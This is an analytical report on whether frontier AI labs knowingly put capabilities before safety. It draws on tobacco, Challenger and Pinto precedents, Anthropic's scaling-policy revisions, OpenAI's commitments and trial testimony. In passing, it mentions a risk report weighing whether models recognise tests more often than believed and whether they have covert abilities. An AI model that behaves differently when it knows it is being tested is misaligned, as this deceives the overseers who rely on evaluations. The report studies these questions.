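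Research reports and internal memos then showed what the companies knew while they were denying it. In 1978 a memo at British American Tobacco acknowledged that most habitual smokers who switch to lighter cigarettes compensate, for instance by inhaling more deeply. A 1991 research report at R.J. Reynolds stated that "we are basically in the nicotine business". Other documents show what particular leaders were told. In 1977 a company lawyer warned Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris, that industry-sponsored research had found that smoke causes emphysema. A vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade body, wrote to its president that a court might one day find that "we are making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes".

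Finally, the records of joint committees and of research funds run by lawyers showed how the companies kept the scheme going as their staff changed. The U.S. Department of Justice's brief opposing a further appeal, *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, relied on former insiders as well as documents. One of them, William Farone, had been a scientist at Philip Morris for eighteen years. He testified that when he discussed the evidence on disease with executives, they talked about how the company should respond and didn't dispute the science.

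The companies argued that Kessler had found intent to deceive by combining what many employees knew, though none of them need have meant to deceive anyone. The appeals judges also doubted such "collective intent" and looked for intent in the individuals who made, ordered or approved the false statements. But they allowed a court to infer that intent. If a company's research repeatedly supports one conclusion, its internal memos accept that conclusion and its chief executive then publicly denies it, a court may conclude that the chief executive knew the denial was false, even without proof that the memos reached that office. Altria Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2010) asked the Supreme Court whether a company can intend fraud when no individual in it did, but the Court declined to hear the case.

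Even with this enormous record, Kessler found that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately chose not to use or sell feasible designs that could have made cigarettes less hazardous. Of all the allegations, this one most resembles the charge that an AI lab knowingly neglects safety. Proving that leaders turned down a workable way to reduce a danger is harder than proving that they lied about it, because it also requires showing that the safer option existed.

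Records can also disappear. Before the trial, the court found that eleven of Philip Morris's most senior executives and officers had violated an order to preserve documents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*. The judge barred them from testifying and fined the company $2.75 million.

### The *Challenger* launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold, letting hot gas leak through a joint in one of the booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against launching if the seals were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged this advice. Thiokol's executives then asked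 for a private discussion, overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's managers had not knowingly broken the rules. She had studied corporate misconduct and expected to find that they had, and the launch does look like a clear case of leaders putting the schedule before safety. She spent years studying NASA's records and transcripts of official interviews, and did interviews of her own. One of the decisions she examined dated from 1985, when NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of damage to the seals and a manager then waived it before every flight. Vaughan found that NASA's procedures allowed such waivers and that managers had followed those procedures, though to outsiders this seemed an obvious violation.

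Vaughan traced the problem to 1981, when engineers first found that hot gas had eroded a seal. The design allowed for no erosion. They investigated, decided the seal had a sufficient margin and a backup behind it, and recommended flying again. The damage came back on later flights, sometimes worse, and each time they compared it with what the shuttle had already survived. She called this the "normalization of deviance". Each decision seemed reasonable in light of the previous one, but the amount of damage people would accept kept growing. On the evening before the launch, the engineers' worry about cold also looked weak by NASA's usual standards, because gas had leaked past the seals on a warm flight too.

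Critics think this excuses the managers too easily. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that Vaughan had emphasized culture when she should have emphasized power, since managers had authority over the engineers and used it. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who refused to sign the approval, described improper pressure from NASA in *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009). In his account, engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that evening NASA expected them to prove it was unsafe. The presidential commission on the accident had already concluded in 1986 that Thiokol's management reversed its position to accommodate a major customer.

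The disagreement is partly about which period matters. Vaughan's evidence is strongest for the years before the launch, when engineers kept recommending flight. Her critics are more convincing about the final evening, when the engineers objected and executives overruled them. The executives made a bad choice that evening, though years of drift had made it look acceptable.

The case also shows why an overridden objection may not distinguish policy from drift. The managers knew about the objection, but many seem to have sincerely thought the engineers were wrong. According to the commission, the NASA officials with the final say on the launch never heard about it. NASA also formally reviewed the seals before flights, so its drift produced signed approvals. Signatures on a lab's release reviews would likewise show that people followed the process, but not that they understood the risk.

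### The Ford Pinto memo

The Pinto, a small car that Ford began selling in 1970, had a fuel tank behind the rear axle that could rupture and catch fire in a rear-end collision. In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* published "Pinto Madness", which made an internal Ford memo notorious. The memo compared the cost of preventing fuel leaks with the value of the lives this would save:

cost = 12.5 million vehicles × $11 = about $137 million

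benefit = (180 deaths × $200,000) + (180 serious burns × $67,000) + (2,100 burned vehicles × $700) = about $49.5 million

The law professor Gary Schwartz showed in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991) that Ford prepared the memo for federal regulators who were considering a new safety standard. In popular accounts, Ford did this sum, saw that paying for deaths was cheaper and sold a dangerous car. But the memo covered cars and light trucks across the American industry, and it dealt with leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. The $200,000 for a life came from the regulators. The memo also dated from 1973, too late to influence the original design.

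Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, go further and argue from original documents and interviews that Ford never made a "decision" to market an unsafe vehicle. They describe the Pinto as a routine outcome of the work of separate units within Ford. They think earlier writers focused too much on decision-makers in one company and ignored the industry and its regulators. Rasmussen explained the Zeebrugge ferry disaster in a similar way.

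Correcting the story of the memo doesn't clear Ford. The jury in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a lawsuit over a fatal Pinto fire, saw better evidence than the memo. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the tank was vulnerable, and a 1971 report for a company review meeting recommended delaying added fuel-tank protection from 1974 to 1976 to save $20.9 million. In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over a different crash, but in 1981 a California appeals court upheld punitive damages in *Grimshaw*, finding enough evidence that management had known of the danger and of cheap ways to reduce it. So it may be too strong to say there was "no decision", at least after the test results came in.

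The 1971 report is much less famous than the 1973 memo, but it is far better evidence because it concerned Ford's own cars, went to people who could act on it and compared two options they had. Readers of the internal documents that came out in the *Musk v. Altman* trial should make the same checks before treating a striking sentence as a policy.

### Four working tests

These cases suggest four tests for any document, order or piece of testimony about a lab.

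An instruction counts as policy only if the person who gave it had the final say on the subject, or was given that power by someone who did. A chief executive's order about releases would normally meet this test. A researcher's message complaining that safety always comes last would not, though it may be useful evidence of an instruction from somebody else. Investigators should also check whether a board or safety committee had already forbidden the action.

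*Knowledge of the risk.* The leader must have known about the danger when making the decision. The best proof is a warning addressed to the leader by name. Without one, it may be enough to show that the danger was so widely known in the lab that its head could hardly have missed it. Such proof was enough for the tobacco executives. But a leader can hear a warning without believing it, so it matters whether the lab's testers disagreed about a result or all thought the model was dangerous.

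A policy requires *a choice between real alternatives*. The lab must have had a safer course available, such as a delay, a limited release or more chips for testing, and the leader must have rejected it. Competitive pressure matters most to this test. A month's delay is still a real alternative if it means losing a month's lead to a rival, but it is less of one if it would have led investors to close the lab. If the policy was conditional on rivals proceeding, the question is whether anyone checked that they were.

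*Enforcement.* The instruction must have changed what people did, including people who disagreed with it. NASA's launch constraint was formally in force but never stopped a flight, which shows that a written rule isn't enough. A lab memo ranking capabilities first would be equally weak evidence if managers ignored it and kept delaying launches for safety. An unwritten policy has no text to examine, so it has to be judged mainly by this test.

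An order that passes the first three tests but not the fourth proves a single deliberate decision, much like the prosecutor's in *Pembaur*.

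## What do the labs' published policies and public statements say?

None of the five frontier labs has published a rule that puts capabilities before safety, but several have published rules that let them take fewer precautions if their rivals do. These conditional rules are the closest published policies to the directive that critics allege. Anthropic's needs the most discussion because the company started with a stricter promise and has explained in detail why it gave that promise up.

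### Anthropic's old pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable, and Anthropic promised to stop if a model was about to become too capable for the safeguards the company had ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

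The promise had an exception, which Anthropic widened over time, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the blog of the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that in that case it would also press the US government to act.

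For the sixteen months before the rewrite, the pledge already had an exception that depended on what rivals did. The exception was in a footnote, and many people read the pledge as binding. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

### What Anthropic removed, and why

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, no longer includes the promise to hold back. Anthropic still commits to keeping its existing safeguards, such as filters that block help with biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. The stricter measures it once planned to adopt alone are now recommendations for the whole industry. One of these is security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers, including some governments, from stealing a model. Anthropic says it will promote the recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

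Anthropic's old policy also had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Crossing it obliged the company to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 on February 10, it found it increasingly hard to rule out that the model had crossed this threshold. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one year. The timing looks convenient, though Anthropic could fairly reply that the old threshold wasn't protecting anyone because nobody knew how to measure it.

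Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is that catastrophic risk is a collective-action problem that no company can solve alone. It says that if it stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research. It adds that this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

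Anthropic gave further reasons when it announced the change. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would serve as a clear warning to the public, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial didn't resolve this uncertainty, partly because stronger models had come out by the time it ended. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic expected. The research institute RAND considers the highest level of security, which would stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have made compliance easy by defining the upper levels loosely, but preferred to admit the problem.

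The collective-action argument is serious, but it depends on the assumption that a pause at Anthropic would change nothing elsewhere. Williams and Freund think a pause could have credibly signaled danger and moved others to act. Nobody has tried a pause at that scale, so it is hard to know whether they are right.

Anthropic's leadership made the change. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic also knew the risks, which it describes in the same document, and could have kept its pledge. The change therefore meets three of the four tests for a policy: authority, knowledge and a real choice. The fourth, enforcement, is unresolved because Anthropic has not yet said that it went ahead with a model it considered unacceptably dangerous.

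### When Anthropic must still delay

A table in an appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations involving competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, which in practice means models that cross the new threshold for automating AI research. The last row covers everything else.

| Situation | What must be true | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Yes, until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
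| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Yes, until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that copying it would cost no more | Not necessarily, though it must make a significant effort to catch up |
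| Any other case | For example, a careless competitor is close behind | No |

In the last row, the situation people worry about most, one rival is close and careless. Anthropic is then not far ahead and its competitors are not all careful, so neither duty to delay applies. Amodei has said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Unless a few months counts as a significant lead, the first row will rarely apply.

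The standard of proof also favours going ahead. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about other companies' secret projects, and it concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell. A more cautious rule would have required the company to delay unless it could show that a careless rival was close. The old policy was nearer to that. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and lower it if others fell short, whereas now it starts lower and adds protection if others do too or if it has a clear lead.

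Still, the rule allows Anthropic to proceed without requiring it to. This is an important difference from a directive to launch, because nothing in version 3.0 forbids a manager from holding back a model.

### Reports and a roadmap in place of the pledge

In place of the pledge, Anthropic offered more disclosure. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals with dates, but Anthropic says these are public goals, not hard commitments.

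If Anthropic thinks the industry's models pose a high risk, and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, its report must compare the company with its competitors and describe what it did to seek regulation. When that reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Trust must both approve the report, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can normally approve by themselves. So if Anthropic ever relies on its rivals' behaviour to excuse a serious risk, there should be a dated document with the reasons and the names of those who agreed, which could be strong evidence for anyone investigating the company.

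Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues through numbered claims, including that the company's models probably have no strong covert abilities. It also lists ways the company could be wrong, such as models recognizing tests more often than it believes, and includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the section on automated research with access to a private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. Anthropic apparently did not need to point to its rivals to make its case, at least on that subject.

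The roadmap is easier to satisfy, since Anthropic sets the goals and judges whether it has met them. By April 2026 it had met a goal to "launch" ambitious security research projects, and it then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves. A harder goal was to build an internal system for finding ways around its safeguards that would outperform all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters since April.

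### The argument over the rewrite

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a blog post. According to Williams and Freund, he accepted that the biggest change was the move away from implied promises to pause. He argued that the old promises had become unrealistic because even the existing safeguards had taken enormous effort and adequate regulation didn't look likely.

The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to announce that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. This is a sensible argument for changing the rules, but an uncomfortable one for Anthropic, which made its earlier threshold decisions under the same incentive.

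Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later changed their minds. They reason that Anthropic had three choices if it couldn't build the required safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind. It could use the exception in the footnote, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the pledge, say so and disclose more. They think the third choice is best, and they had never thought a pause was very likely.

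They still worry that the change makes a dangerous launch more likely, because a company that publishes a report admitting unacceptable risk will face less outcry than one that breaks a promise to pause. They also worry that other labs may copy the weaker promises without the reports. And they think Anthropic could have made more commitments that didn't depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases its most capable models. Those omissions are hard to blame on competitors, since a board vote takes very little time.

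Other critics see the rewrite as part of a pattern. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included it in a list of Anthropic's failings, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin also objects that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker framework to comply with the law, and that this framework sets no binding rules for models Anthropic uses internally. He also quotes Anthropic's comment, made after the White House reached an accord with AI companies in 2026, that "you can't do safety from second place".

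That remark is about as close as any lab has come to saying that capabilities come first. Taken literally, it makes being at the front a precondition for safety, which gives the lab a reason to put speed first in any particular week. Amodei doesn't quite hold this view. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from November, describes a strategy of showing that responsible practices are possible and so pushing competitors to adopt them. Amodei writes that this works better from the lead but still works to some extent from behind, and admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

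Amodei answered Calvin with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made, including delaying the model Mythos, filtering biological information very aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that these were large sacrifices, but suspects that in several cases other considerations forced the decision. Both lists were selected by people with a case to make. Together they are consistent with a lab that makes sacrifices for safety fairly often but won't give up its position at the frontier.

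### What has changed since February 2026

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. Version 3.1, in April, added that the company may pause even where the appendix doesn't require it. Anthropic described this as a clarification, which is accurate because any company may stop selling its product. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. Version 3.2 gave the Trust its new powers over outside reviews.

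Version 3.3, in May, rewrote the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Previously, a model crossed it by significantly helping a capable team. Now the model must be able to replace one of the few hundred or so specialists in the world who could do the work, which is probably a harder test to meet. Version 3.4, in July, requires Anthropic to give the complete Risk Report to at least 200 staff, instead of everyone with regular clearance. Anthropic explained that the company was growing and some of the material was very sensitive. But the change also means that fewer people could notice if the public version left out something important. The same update requires Anthropic to disclose, at least in general terms, whenever it has cut something from a public report.

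The threshold for automated research has changed the most. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of progress, which Anthropic now defines as making as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 9 times in one year and 81 times in two, so a doubled pace means a gain of about 81 times in a single year. Under version 3.4, the pace must be double what it would have been without AI's help and also double the fastest sustained pace the company saw before AI contributed much. So if progress from other sources stopped and AI only replaced it, the threshold would not apply, however much of the work AI was doing.

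Each of these changes is modest and comes with a reason, but gradual weakening usually looks that way to the people involved. Anthropic's board has to approve every change, however, and the company keeps a public log, so nobody there will be able to say they didn't notice if the policy ends up much weaker than it was in 2023.

METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR used the company's private figures to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic disclosed in its stock market listing prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement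 in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

Meeting the AI self-improvement threshold requires Anthropic to carry out plans such as recording all its critical development work and having AI search the records for problems, but it doesn't require the company to stop. Anthropic is considering a further update to preserve human control over how it develops frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

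In an essay on November 30, Amodei announced a rule outside the policy: Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. He says this wait may grow. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, in The Straits Times, reports that the same essay recommended a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days. This is a rare case where a lab has put numbers on both what it thinks everyone should do and what it will do alone, and the two differ by at least 46 days. Competitive pressure is the obvious explanation for most of that gap.

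Amodei also wants a law to block companies from training or deploying models past certain thresholds unless safety has kept up. Anthropic voluntarily committed to much the same restriction in 2023.

### OpenAI's charter, framework and undertakings

OpenAI's best-known promise about competition puts safety ahead of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In the charter, the company worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

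In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. On paper this is the most demanding promise any lab has made, since keeping it would mean dropping out of the race. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough, how close it is and what assistance would mean, and the charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. If OpenAI thinks its competitors are reckless, or further behind than they claim, it never has to act on the clause. It has kept competing with Anthropic, which some former OpenAI staff founded over concerns about safety. That doesn't prove bad faith, but it suggests that the clause has little influence on everyday decisions.

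The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, has a conditional rule like Anthropic's. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area, on the theory that the danger already exists. It must first rigorously confirm that such a release has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

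OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's rule in some ways. It requires an actual event, while Anthropic's rule requires only a lack of strong evidence about its rivals. It also requires OpenAI to stay more careful than the company it is reacting to. But this minimum is only as high as the standards of the least careful developer that matters. If every lab adopted the same clause, one developer's reckless release could lead all the others to lower their standards to slightly above that developer's, while each truthfully claimed to be more careful than the worst.

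OpenAI has to announce any adjustment, so the clause is fairly easy to check, and the company has not highlighted using it in any major launch. The wording may change, since Constantin reported in 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI also now has a separate framework for regulators, so a reader has to check which document governed a given model.

OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware carry more weight than either document, because officials with legal powers required them as a condition of the 2025 restructuring. For instance, the committee can halt a release even when the company's own thresholds would allow it.

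OpenAI's stated rule that directors must consider only the mission on safety matters is evidence against a policy of putting capabilities first. But the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely believe that humanity benefits from getting AGI sooner. The rule excludes financial considerations, but directors could still favor speed out of impatience or a belief that OpenAI must win because the alternatives are worse.

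### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three labs have published less about how they would respond to a reckless rival. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is close to the policy Anthropic adopted a year later. The lab presents its safeguards as recommendations for the industry, and says that they protect society only if all the relevant companies use them and that its own adoption may depend on whether others follow. The framework attracted much less criticism than Anthropic's rewrite, probably because Google had never made a pledge it could be accused of abandoning.

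Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, accounts for competitors' models in its definition of a dangerous model. Under the framework, Meta will stop developing a model that poses a "critical" risk it can't reduce. But a model counts as dangerous only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophe. A Meta model doesn't meet that definition if a competitor's model already offers the same help, so Meta needs no separate clause about competitors.

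xAI's Risk Management Framework, from August 2025, relies more on test scores. One of its criteria for deployment is that a model should lie less than half the time on a benchmark that measures honesty under pressure. It is at least a definite number that an outsider can check. It's also so lenient that a lab could put capabilities first for years without ever breaking it.

Rival labs have similar conditional rules, which weakens any argument that one lab's rule reflects its leader's peculiar priorities. Competitive pressure could explain the similarity, as could copying, since many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

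### What leaders and mission statements say

Sam Altman's public tone has changed considerably. In an early 2015 blog post, months before OpenAI launched, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote that the takeoff had started and felt much less strange than one might expect. Critics cite the contrast as evidence that OpenAI stopped caring about safety.

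The later essay does not fit that reading well. In it, Altman suggests that the best path might be to solve the alignment problem and then concentrate on making superintelligence cheap and widely available, which, taken at face value, puts safety first. The essay's calmer tone could come from ten years of working with systems that had not yet caused a disaster, or from having a product to sell. We can infer very little from the tone about what Altman instructs managers to do when a test overruns.

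American nonprofits must state their mission in their tax returns each year. For several years, OpenAI's was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", unconstrained by a need to make money. In its return for 2024, OpenAI dropped both the word "safely" and the phrase about money. Dropping "safely" may only have brought the return into line with OpenAI's 2018 charter, which also states the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, without the word "safely", but goes on to discuss safety at length. The removal of the phrase about money is probably more informative, since OpenAI was by then preparing to give investors ordinary shares.

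Anthropic has come closest to publicly ranking safety above speed. Its founders told investors in 2026 that developing AI safely may require slowing the growth of its capabilities, especially when AI itself is driving that growth, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. Amodei wrote in November that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but also that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Amodei doesn't explain why Anthropic would notice in time that it had been wrong. His promise is only as reliable as the process Anthropic uses to judge whether AI can be built safely, and the people in charge of that process would lose a great deal by concluding that it can't.

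In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it. The company's policy is conditional in the same way. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by stressing how dangerous they are.

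### Cheap statements and costly ones

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, even if it is false. Almost any lab would say that safety is a priority, whatever its leaders had decided in private. Suppose 95% of labs with a directive to put capabilities first would say it, and 98% of labs that had only drifted that way. (These numbers are invented, like those in the earlier example.) The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.98, or about 0.97. Someone who thought a directive was 20% likely before hearing the statement should think it 19.5% likely afterward.

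The same reasoning applies to the fact that no lab has announced such a directive. Leaders who had one would hardly ever say so. If 5% of them would, and 0.1% of leaders without one would seem to announce one by speaking carelessly, then an announcement would raise the probability of a directive from 20% to 93%, but silence lowers it only to about 19%. The clean public record that this section began with is therefore very weak evidence that no directive exists.

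Admissions against interest are more informative because a reasonable person would usually make such a damaging statement only if they believed it was true. American courts allow some second-hand statements as evidence on similar grounds. Anthropic, for example, acknowledged that it could not keep to its safety standards alone. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported, and the company lost some of its most sympathetic supporters. We should believe that Anthropic's leaders consider themselves constrained by rivals, though this doesn't show that they are right.

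Admitting some small lapses does a company's reputation more good than harm. In 2024 Anthropic volunteered that it had broken its own rules in several small ways. These included finishing one round of tests three days late and not using some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities in other tests. It judged that none of this had added much risk, and extended the testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

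In October 2026 Anthropic warned investors in its stock market prospectus that it might not recognise a sharp acceleration in its own progress until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from investors who might later sue over omissions, so Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to include the disclosure. It is therefore better evidence that Anthropic had missed an acceleration than that its leaders were sincerely concerned.

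A lab can also back its words by giving something up. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had paused the general release of new frontier models. He called the delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) presents the delays and the rise in share price together, along with the safety community's growing criticism of Anthropic.

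If investors reward a delay, it is much weaker evidence that the company sacrificed something. They may have taken it to mean that Anthropic was comfortably ahead, or that it would face fewer lawsuits and less hostile regulation. The share price may also have moved for unrelated reasons, and one day's trading is a poor measure of how much a delay hurts the company. The lost time is more tangible. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up half the lead, and a higher share price doesn't restore it. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. An extension that let a competitor overtake Anthropic would be far harder to explain as marketing.

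## What do OpenAI's internal documents and sworn testimony show?

OpenAI's internal documents and the sworn testimony of its leaders contain a great deal about whether Sam Altman, its chief executive, told his colleagues the truth, but much less about whether he put capabilities before safety. Nobody has reported finding an order to put capabilities first. These sources should be better evidence than anything the labs publish about themselves, because people are usually franker in private notes than in press releases, and lying under oath is a crime.

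### The memos, the notes and the trial

Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before leaving to co-found Anthropic, kept more than 200 pages of notes on his time at OpenAI, according to Tech Brew. In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, compiled a separate document after the independent directors asked him for evidence about Altman. He has said under oath that it was 52 pages long, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). *The New Yorker* put the total at about 70 pages, perhaps because it included a similar memo that Sutskever sent the directors about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Sutskever used disappearing messages because he feared leaks.

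Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz drew on both collections for an investigation that *The New Yorker* published in April 2026. They also conducted more than 100 interviews, according to Tom's Guide's *‘Almost a sociopathic lack of concern’*. They wrote that "neither collection of documents contains a smoking gun", as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, and found an accumulation of alleged deceptions, any one of which a reader might dismiss. The article reports no directive to put capabilities first, though one would have been its most important finding.

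Some summaries of the investigation make stronger claims. Tech Brew says it builds a case that OpenAI "systematically abandoned" its founding commitment to safety, and that Altman repeatedly chose to give safety promises lower priority. This doesn't contradict the remark about the smoking gun, since the investigation also relies on interviews and covers about a decade. But a company can abandon a commitment quite thoroughly by drifting away from it, without a policy of doing so. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), some directors concluded from the documents that Altman could not be trusted with his role. That is a judgement about his character, and it could be right even if he had no policy on safety.

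The rest of the record comes from *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued Altman, Brockman and the company, accusing them of betraying its charitable mission. He also sued Microsoft. The lawsuit forced former executives and directors to testify under oath and made public many documents that OpenAI had kept private.

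Even formal records should be read with some care. When OpenAI created its first for-profit company, Holden Karnofsky, then a director, objected that the plan undervalued the nonprofit. Notes from the time, which thezvi quotes from the investigation, record that he voted against the plan, but the official minutes record that he abstained. OpenAI says that several employees remember him abstaining.

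### Where safety comes up in the private papers

Sutskever wrote on the first page of his memo that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" and set his executives against one another. He concluded that such behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". This could be true even if Altman had never expressed a preference between capabilities and safety. When OpenAI's lawyer took Sutskever through parts of the memo at his deposition in October 2025, most of the questions were about management quarrels, such as who should run research and what Altman had told whom. The main exception was a section about the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4.

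Amodei's notes deal with safety more directly. In 2019, when OpenAI was negotiating Microsoft's first investment, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The charter's promise to stop competing with a careful rival and help it instead was at the top, and Altman agreed to it. As the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a provision that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he told *The New Yorker*. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision existed, even though Amodei read it aloud to him, and conceded only when another colleague confirmed it. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

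This provision comes closest to a policy of anything in the two collections, because it was a written rule for future cases. It meant that Microsoft, an investor, could have blocked a merger with a careful rival that was close to AGI, even if merging was the best way to help that rival. But the rule was narrow. OpenAI could still have stopped competing or helped in some other way, and Microsoft might have agreed to the merger.

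Amodei now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors, which gives him a reason to think badly of Altman. He wrote the notes before that company existed, so they are better evidence than his recent recollections. But he wasn't neutral then either. Sutskever testified that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, conditions Sutskever thought were unfair.

Farrow and Marantz also describe an early fundraising idea that staff called the "countries plan". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said Brockman wanted to set up a kind of prisoner's dilemma in which every nation had to fund OpenAI because it would be dangerous not to. Page Hedley, a policy adviser, was appalled that colleagues were discussing what would happen if they sold the technology to Vladimir Putin. Executives raised the plan with at least one potential donor, then dropped it after several employees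 talked about quitting. Brockman says he was never serious about it.

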